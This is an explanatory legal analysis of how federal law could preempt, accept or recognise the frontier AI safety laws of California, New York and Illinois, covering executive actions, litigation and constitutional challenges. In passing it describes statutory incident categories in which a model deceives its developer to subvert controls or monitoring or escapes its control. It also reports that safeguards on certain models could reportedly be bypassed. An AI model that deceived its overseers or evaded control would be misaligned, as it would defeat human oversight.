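# Preemption, Equivalence and Mutual Recognition Between Federal and State Frontier AI Rules

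## What do the state laws require, and how could federal law relate to them?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted such laws: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 (rewritten in March 2026) and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has enacted none, though several bills are pending.

The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois law covers. Neither builds separate models for different states, so from January 1, 2027, a single nationwide release will bring duties toward an emergency-services office in California, a financial regulator in New York and an emergency management agency in Illinois. Each state's attorney general can sue for penalties. A federal regulator, if Congress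 creates one, could add a fourth set of duties. Congress could also cancel the state duties, or the states could accept a report filed with the federal government as meeting their own requirements.

### The three laws

The statutes are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, cited here in its rewritten form; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the Illinois Act).

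All three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

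The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

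| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Same | Same |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
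| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every 3 months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule, with a role for the agency's agreement |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
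| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |

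A frontier AI framework sets out how a large developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover the same ten topics in each state, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model), and the risks of using the model inside the company before anyone outside has access. Although the developer writes the framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it.

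Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each release, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far third-party evaluators took part. It must periodically send the state summaries of the risk from its internal use of its models, and the state keeps these summaries confidential.

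Critical safety incidents are the events that a frontier developer must report to the government. The three statutes list the same four:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

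Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed, so developers will probably have to think about it most often.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil-penalty sections of all three statutes name only large frontier developers. On a plain reading, a company with $200 million in revenue must report an incident but faces no penalty under those sections if it fails to.

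### How far the texts match

The definitions match almost word for word, as the legislators intended. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The March amendments met these concerns by aligning the act with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature repealed its earlier article and replaced it with one modeled on California's law. Illinois then used the same template. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, with the Illinois audit as the prominent exception.

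Law firms disagree about how to characterize the combined effect of the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) similarly describes what is essentially a national framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

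Both descriptions are right, for different duties. The national-standard view holds up well where a developer only has to publish something. One framework on one website can cover the ten topics for all three states, provided it meets New York's wording, which calls for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each topic. California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. The transparency report is easier still, because each statute lets the developer include the required facts in a larger document such as a system card, the technical description that developers already tend to publish with a new model. Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries, which adds some formatting work.

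Filings with an agency work differently, and incident reports are the clearest example. Suppose engineers at a large developer learn enough on a Monday morning to form a reasonable belief that a model has been deceiving them in the way the statutes describe. The New York and Illinois reports are due by Thursday morning, and the Illinois one must go to both the agency and the attorney general. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which SB 53 does not define. If that was also Monday, the California report is due on the Tuesday two weeks later. A cautious developer would file everywhere by Thursday, so California's longer deadline may give it little relief in practice. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger causes less trouble because all three statutes direct that disclosure to whatever police or public-safety authority fits the incident, so one urgent call might well satisfy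 all of them.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. SB 53 imposes neither duty.

California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against employees responsible for handling safety incidents who report a serious danger or a violation, but New York's act has no whistleblower section. California and Illinois also both require a large developer to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly cites this channel as a way Illinois goes beyond California. California's SB 53 also lets courts award attorney's fees to an employee who wins,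 and once the employee has shown that the protected report contributed to the retaliation, the developer has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The Illinois General Assembly postponed the framework and audit requirements to 2028 but set no separate date for the transparency report. Illinois therefore seems to require large developers to summarize assessments made under their frameworks a year before it requires them to have a framework. This should rarely matter, because California has required a framework since January 2026.

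The present match may also not last. New York's new office can make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as what a developer must disclose after an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, finds that some of the act's provisions differ markedly from California's even though the definitions have converged. SB 53, however, provides for alignment with federal definitions. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, and its recommendations must align with any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The legislature would have to act on these recommendations for the definitions to change.

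### The federal side in December 2026

As of December 4, 2026, no federal statute specifically regulates frontier AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals in Congress, one of them still a discussion draft, and notes that none would override stronger state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and that the safety accord AI executives signed with President Trump on September 29 was one of a set of voluntary measures.

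The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, already tests advanced models before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, lists agreements between CAISI and five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House group, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Federal test results, and perhaps audit reports, may therefore exist well before any federal statute.

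### Four ways the two levels could fit together

With *parallel duties*, each government applies its own rule and the developer obeys them all. After an incident, the developer files one report with each state and another with a federal agency, each on its own deadline. This is the default, and all three state laws provide for it by stating that their duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". The three states currently treat one another the same way, since none accepts a report made to another state.

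*Federal displacement* removes the state duty. The developer reports the incident to the federal agency, and California can no longer penalize the developer for not reporting it to the state. Only federal law can do this, and the state does not have to consent.

Under *one-way acceptance*, the state law stays in force, but one government agrees to treat compliance with the other's rule as compliance with its own. If the developer reports the incident to the federal agency under the federal rule, Illinois counts its own reporting duty as met. Each of the three state laws already has an equivalence clause that allows this for incident reporting, but the clause applies only to federal rules that the state's agency has designated. A federal agency could also count a report made to a state as meeting the federal duty, but no state can require it to do so.

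Under *mutual recognition*, the state and federal governments each accept compliance with the other's rules. A developer that has properly reported an incident to either New York or the federal agency does not have to report it to the other. This requires a commitment from both sides. The states have passed laws covering all or part of their side, but the federal side would need a statute, or at least a rule from an agency with the authority to make one.

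The most important difference between displacement and acceptance is who decides whether the federal rule is good enough. Under displacement, Congress decides, even if its rule is weaker than the state's, whereas under acceptance the state decides and can reverse its decision if the federal rule gets worse.

### Accepting compliance and accepting evidence

A government can accept a report, test result or audit made for another regulator as evidence and still decide for itself whether the developer has met its own law. This only saves the developer from producing the same material twice. If the government instead accepts compliance with the other regulator's rules as compliance with its own, it makes no further inquiry.

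The distinction matters when two governments define an incident differently, as they realistically might. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, also used the term "critical safety incident". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition did not require actual harm and left out the case of a model using deception to evade its developer's controls. If a federal reporting law used that definition, a developer whose model had deceived it without yet hurting anyone might not have to report the deception to the federal agency. California might not receive a report either if it had accepted compliance with the federal rule as compliance with its own. If California had only agreed to accept federal reports as evidence, the developer would still owe it a report on the deception, because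 California would still be applying its own definition.

Conversely, a dangerous event that injured no one could be reportable under the federal draft but missing from the states' list. A state that received the federal report would then learn of an event that its own law did not require the developer to disclose.

California and Illinois are already allowed to pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York's office may pass them to other governmental entities at its discretion. But none of the three statutes requires a federal agency to rely on the reports it receives or excuses the developer from filing again.

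### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes valid federal law supreme over state law and requires state judges to follow federal law where the two conflict. This displacement of state law is called preemption. "Federal law" here covers statutes and the regulations that an agency issues within the powers Congress has given it, but not bills that have yet to be enacted.

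In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law, and courts then have to determine which state laws the wording covers. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, is an example. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, its framework would have taken precedence over new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

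A preemptive statute often also has a savings clause, which preserves some or all state law. DLA Piper's *US Federal*, an analysis of the Great American AI Act, points out that the draft exempted state laws of "general applicability". On that reading, many state AI laws, such as rules for companion chatbots, would have survived, but the three frontier laws could have been preempted.

In implied preemption, Congress has not said that state law must yield, or not clearly, and a court infers it. Lawyers distinguish a few routes to that inference:

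- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves the states no room. A court might ask whether a detailed federal licensing system for frontier models had this effect.
- Impossibility: no one can obey both laws. Two different deadlines do not create this problem, since the developer can meet the shorter one. A federal order forbidding a developer to describe an incident to anyone outside a federal agency would, because Illinois requires a description within 72 hours. (The state laws let developers redact *published* documents to comply with federal law. That permission does not mention incident reports.)
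- Obstacle: a developer could obey both, but the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. If Congress had set up a single confidential reporting channel to keep vulnerabilities secret, a developer might argue that three further state filings defeat its purpose.

Separately, a federal rule could be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours. With a floor, Illinois could cut its own deadline to 48 hours and developers would have to meet it. California could keep its 15 days, but developers would still have to report to the federal agency within 72 hours. With a ceiling, Illinois could not set a deadline shorter than 72 hours. Whether it could still require its own copy of the report would depend on how Congress had worded the ceiling, since a limit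 on deadlines does not necessarily restrict who can receive reports.

Federal law can also displace only part of a state law. Under one of its clauses, SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The clause probably changes little, since the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without it, but "to the extent" reflects how preemption usually works. A federal statute that replaced only state incident reporting would leave California's whistleblower protections in force, and very likely the Illinois audit too.

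## Can the federal government set state AI laws aside without a new statute?

Without a new statute from Congress, the Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws using powers it already holds. On December 11, 2025, less than three months after California enacted SB 53, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. So far the order has mainly affected a Colorado discrimination law, and it has not removed any duty from SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act.

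### Why the order itself preempts nothing

An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies. It can override state law only if the President uses a power granted by the Constitution, a federal statute or a treaty. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas, because neither a treaty nor a statute had given the President that power.

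Foreign affairs are a partial exception. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court set aside a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the President had made with foreign governments. The December order concerns domestic regulation and is not based on any such agreement.

The order's drafters seem to have accepted this limit. They wrote that the administration must act with Congress to create a national standard, and in the meantime they directed agencies to sue, withhold money and consider new rules. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the order's litigation task force cannot change a company's obligations until a court grants an injunction. It adds that the Commerce Department must first refer the state law to the Justice Department, but the order lets the Attorney General challenge any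 state AI law that conflicts with the President's policy and seems unlawful, even without a referral.

### The Justice Department's cases

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum to Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Under the executive order, the task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order lets it argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The order also allows challenges to laws that are "otherwise unlawful", which the legal think tank LawAI interprets as covering any other argument the department can devise.

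The department has taken part in two known cases, both of which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had started.

The first concerned Colorado's AI Act, which prohibited "algorithmic discrimination" and was the only state law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to intervene on April 24. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between protected groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports the department's view that the act compelled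 developers to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics. Equal protection is not one of the two theories the order names.

In a commentary on the order's first six months, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) counts Colorado as the task force's first win. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department intervened, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. That speed suggests the judge was acting on the state's agreement and had not decided whether the law was constitutional. Colorado's legislature then moved to replace the act with a narrower one, and in July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the original was gone. The administration got the result it wanted, but probably no precedent it could use against another state.

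The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page tracking the case, dates xAI's complaint to July 27, five days before the ban took effect. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government argue a point without joining the case. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department cited the December order and objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate image was broader than the federal one. Minnesota's definition would cover, for example, a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The department also warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security".

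Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) called this a defeat for the Justice Department too, though a narrow one. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the challenge was likely to succeed on the merits. xAI has appealed.

Neither case targets SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act, and no federal suit appears to challenge any of the three. The arguments from Colorado and Minnesota would not help much in such a suit, because the frontier laws impose no duties about protected groups or intimate images. A warning about national security is a ground for striking down a state law only if it connects to a federal rule that the state law obstructs. No federal regulation of frontier developers' reporting exists yet, so the preemption theory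 has little basis.

A suit would also be easier with a company as plaintiff. WLF notes that the department relied on xAI in Colorado and would have a harder time in cases it brings alone. Not every developer would volunteer, since Anthropic has argued for reading federal preemption narrowly, in favor of the states. xAI seems more likely to, since it has already sued two states.

In November the Justice Department announced another AI task force. It will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serve as the department's main link to the White House's SI Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). That description does not include challenging state laws.

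### The Commerce list and the broadband money

The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include at least the laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and the laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The frontier laws do not fit the first description, but an official who disliked them could argue that they fit the second.

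Commerce had still not published the list by June 22, according to WLF, and does not appear to have done so since. The list is meant to identify state laws for the Justice Department to challenge and states that could lose federal money. Developers would still have to comply with any law on it.

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress funded in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. S&P Global put the program at $42.45 billion, with roughly $21 billion going to building networks. The order directed Commerce to make states with listed laws ineligible for the remaining "non-deployment" funds, also about $21 billion. The department was supposed to issue a notice setting out this condition by the same March deadline, and missed that too.

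The legal theory is that the federal government can decide who receives its grants. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), however, Congress must state a grant's conditions clearly, and they must relate to the purpose of the spending. Congress did not attach a condition about AI laws to the broadband program, so Commerce would have to base one on the existing statute. By the time of S&P Global's report, Commerce had already approved 50 of the 56 state and territorial proposals. The order includes the qualification "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and the law may allow very little.

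Even a lawful funding condition would leave the state law in force, because California could give up the money and keep SB 53. The order also told every federal agency to consider whether it could require states that receive discretionary grants to make a binding promise not to enforce a disfavored AI law while the grant lasts. If New York signed such a promise, its attorney general would stop seeking penalties under the RAISE Act for that period, and developers might treat the act as suspended. This is probably the closest the order comes to setting a frontier law aside, and it requires the state's agreement.

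### The FCC and the FTC

The order's most relevant instruction for frontier developers directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would cover the same subjects as the state transparency and incident reports. The FCC's 90-day deadline starts running only when Commerce publishes its list, so Commerce's delay has also delayed the FCC.

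If the FCC proceeds, it will need to show that Congress gave it authority over AI developers. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it power to act. The FCC's main statute covers communication by wire and radio. Chatbots reach users over the internet, as almost every modern product does, but a company's procedure for testing a model for biological weapons risk is not communication in that sense. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to bar state net-neutrality rules in an area where the agency had disclaimed authority to regulate. An FCC disclosure standard for AI would probably face the same objection.

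The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made more progress. The order required it to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC missed the March deadline but published a proposal in July, which it had not finalized when the comment period closed on July 31. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the FTC would use Section 5 against companies that secretly steer their systems' outputs toward ideological or other undisclosed goals. The argument is that if a state law forces a company to do this, complying with it means deceiving customers in violation of federal law. The FTC cited Colorado's act as an example and proposed to treat such a law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

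The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, objected that the statement exceeds the commission's powers under Section 5 and cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced. Another weakness is that an agency's policy statement normally gives the agency's reading of the law and does not bind courts, so a company would still have to persuade a judge that the conflict was real.

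The FTC's theory does not obviously apply to the frontier laws, which do not prescribe what a model should answer. If anything, a developer that publishes a framework and ignores it is closer to the deception Section 5 prohibits.

The order may have discouraged some legislatures. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by about mid-2026, and suggested that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting without much reducing the number of laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI increasingly often six months after the order. New York finished rewriting its frontier AI law and Illinois enacted one while the order was in place.

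### The Commerce Clause challenge

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has not legislated. The doctrine mainly bars protectionism, so a state cannot favor its own businesses over those of other states. The order's complaint that state AI laws regulate "beyond State borders" depends on a broader version of the doctrine, which the Supreme Court considered in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

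The case concerned a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. California gets nearly all its pork from elsewhere, so most of the cost of changing the enclosures fell on farmers in other states. The pork producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against them. They argued for a rule that a state law is always, or almost always, invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. The justices unanimously rejected that rule.

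The producers' second argument relied on a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. This argument also failed, but by five votes to four, and the five did not all agree on why. Four justices thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Justice Barrett thought they had, but she concluded that judges could not weigh that burden against a moral interest in animal welfare. The other four would have let the claim continue.

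A Texas developer challenging the RAISE Act would struggle to show discrimination, since the computing and revenue thresholds are the same for a New York company. It could show that the Act affects its conduct everywhere, because it sells one model nationally and cannot follow a separate safety framework for New York users. But the pork producers made much the same argument about a national supply chain, and their members faced the cost of rebuilding barns, whereas the RAISE Act requires documents and reports.

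The balancing test gives the developer a slightly stronger argument. Five justices in *Ross* were willing to treat the costs of one state's rule on a national industry as a substantial burden. The developer could add up the cost of three sets of filings and argue that one federal report would protect the public just as well. New York would answer that the duties fall mostly on large developers, that no federal report exists, and that the duties improve the chance of preventing a catastrophe. Preventing a catastrophe is a conventional safety interest that judges are used to weighing, unlike animal welfare. The developer's argument is strongest against the Illinois audit, the most expensive single duty, although a yearly audit still seems a modest burden for companies of that size.

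A developer's best argument may concern conduct that involves no sale in the state. A pork producer could avoid California's rule by not selling there, but the frontier laws define a developer by the model it has trained, wherever it did so, and their reporting duties extend to models used only inside the company. *Ross* left open whether a state may directly regulate out-of-state transactions that have no connection to it. If a developer did no business in Illinois and lost control of an unreleased model in Texas, it would have a serious objection to an Illinois reporting duty. Illinois could reply that a catastrophic risk elsewhere could reach its residents, or could ask the court to read the statute as covering only developers with some tie to the state. The problem is unlikely to affect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer their models in all three states and have their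 headquarters in California. A court could also exempt a developer with no tie to the state and leave the law in force for others.

### The First Amendment challenge

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people or companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech with particular content. Under this test, which states often fail, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

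Courts review commercial disclosure requirements more leniently. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this standard to a California law that required clinics opposed to abortion to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion, but said it was not questioning traditional health and safety warnings.

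A court would have to decide whether the contents of a frontier AI framework are facts about a product or opinions on a disputed subject. Much of a framework is factual, such as which measures protect model weights and whether the developer uses outside assessors. But the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous is a judgment, and AI researchers disagree about it. A developer that thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated might object to writing any public document about it.

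Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, support that developer. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked part of a law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and disinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because the state was making companies express views on controversial categories of speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce it. That requirement closely resembles SB 53 in form, since both involve written risk assessments and mitigation plans, and the court blocked it even though the reports did not have to be public.

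California would reply that both cases were about lawful speech. The state was pressing companies to form opinions on which posts or videos were harmful, and the court suspected it of trying to influence what they removed. SB 53 concerns the risk that a model will help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or escape control. A model's instructions for making a nerve agent may be text, but a company's policy on preventing them has little in common with its policy on political extremism. California also leaves the conclusion to the developer, which can write that it considers the risk low and explain why.

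Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks before any state required them. This also helps the states, because it makes it harder to portray a framework as a statement the government forced on an unwilling speaker. If a court did apply strict scrutiny, preventing mass casualties would surely count as a compelling interest, but the states would be weaker on tailoring. A court could ask why the framework has to be public when the developer could file it confidentially with the state. California would answer that outsiders, including customers and independent researchers, cannot check whether a company keeps promises they have never seen.

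The states have the stronger argument under current doctrine, but this challenge is more serious than the one based on the Commerce Clause, especially in California. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. A state that lost would probably lose only part of its law. A court that objected to public risk assessments could leave the confidential incident reports and the whistleblower protections in place.

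### Export controls on an Anthropic model

In June 2026 the administration showed that it could control a frontier model under an existing statute. On the 12th, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to press reports, a US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

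On June 26 Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the time was spent working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

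Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented, and a letter from members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), described it as a significant new application. Mayer Brown identifies two main legal doubts. First, Commerce had advised since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Second, one of the regulations Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but the withdrawal probably removed most of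 the practical reason for the case.

For those 18 days the federal government had more control over a frontier model than any of the three state laws provides. But the license requirement did not displace the state duties, because it governed who could use the models. SB 53, the only one of the three laws then in effect, governs what a developer publishes and reports, so Anthropic could obey both. If its engineers had discovered a critical safety incident on June 15, California's 15-day reporting deadline would still have applied. If Anthropic had substantially modified Fable 5 before restoring access, it would have owed a new transparency report.

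A conflict was possible in narrow cases. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. If an incident report had contained such technology and the California official assigned to read it was a foreign national, Anthropic might have needed a federal license to send the full report. Assuming Commerce's order was valid, federal law would have prevailed, but only for the restricted details. Anthropic would still have had to tell California about the incident.

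## If Congress passes a law that is silent or unclear about the states, what survives?

Suppose Congress passes an act in 2027 that regulates much of what the state laws regulate. It requires every large frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to a Commerce Department agency within 15 days, to file its frontier AI framework with that agency, which keeps it confidential, and to hire a federally approved auditor each year. The act doesn't mention state law. A developer has an incident, reports it to the federal agency on day 14, and never files the report that New York requires within 72 hours. New York's attorney general sues, and the developer argues that the federal act preempts the state reporting requirement.

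New York would probably win, and most provisions of the three state laws would survive an act like this. The incident-reporting requirements are the most vulnerable to preemption.

The judge would have to work out what Congress intended, mainly from the text and structure of the act. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that any federal rule said to displace state law must come from the Constitution or a valid statute. The Court repeated this in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a suit against a military contractor. The developer therefore could not rely on a general feeling that AI is a national matter.

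### The presumption against preemption

Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' "historic police powers" (their general power to protect health, safety and welfare) unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Preventing mass casualties is an obvious use of those powers, so the presumption ought to favor New York.

It is hard to predict how much the presumption against preemption would help the states. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) finds that the Supreme Court has invoked the presumption inconsistently, and lists several cases that found preemption without mentioning it. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a case about oil tankers, the Court refused to apply the presumption where the federal government had a long history of regulating. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court applied it to drug labels, which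 the federal government had regulated for more than a century.

Frontier AI has no comparable federal history. The developer might argue that the subject belongs to national security, and three justices would have some sympathy. In his *Hencely* dissent, Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, would drop the presumption in areas that the Constitution reserves to the federal government, such as war. But the other six justices let a soldier bring a state-law claim over a bombing on an American base in Afghanistan. If that claim could go ahead, a link between AI and national security should not be enough to defeat a reporting law.

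### Has Congress taken over the field?

In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule that made it a state crime for foreign nationals to fail to carry registration papers that federal law already required. Congress had created a complete registration system with its own penalties, which left no room for state rules, even ones that copied or supported federal requirements.

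If a court viewed frontier AI safety the same way, federal law would preempt the state reporting, framework and audit requirements. It would also preempt California's 15-day reporting requirement, even though its deadline matches the federal one.

However, a detailed federal statute is not enough to show that Congress has taken over a field. In *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the Court let a Florida county regulate blood-plasma donation alongside extensive federal rules. It warned against inferring that Congress has done so whenever an agency deals with a problem comprehensively.

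Even where federal law occupies a field, such as nuclear safety, the Supreme Court may define that field narrowly. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company challenged Virginia's ban on uranium mining, arguing that the state's real concern was radiation from later processing, which federal regulators control. The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Congress had given those regulators authority over milling, transfer, use and disposal, but not over mining on private land, and a majority refused to examine Virginia's motives.

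The whistleblower sections in California and Illinois therefore look fairly safe, since the hypothetical act does not address retaliation. *English v. General Electric* (1990) also supports them. The Court let a whistleblower at a nuclear facility sue under state law because the suit had no "direct and substantial" effect on the facility's safety decisions.

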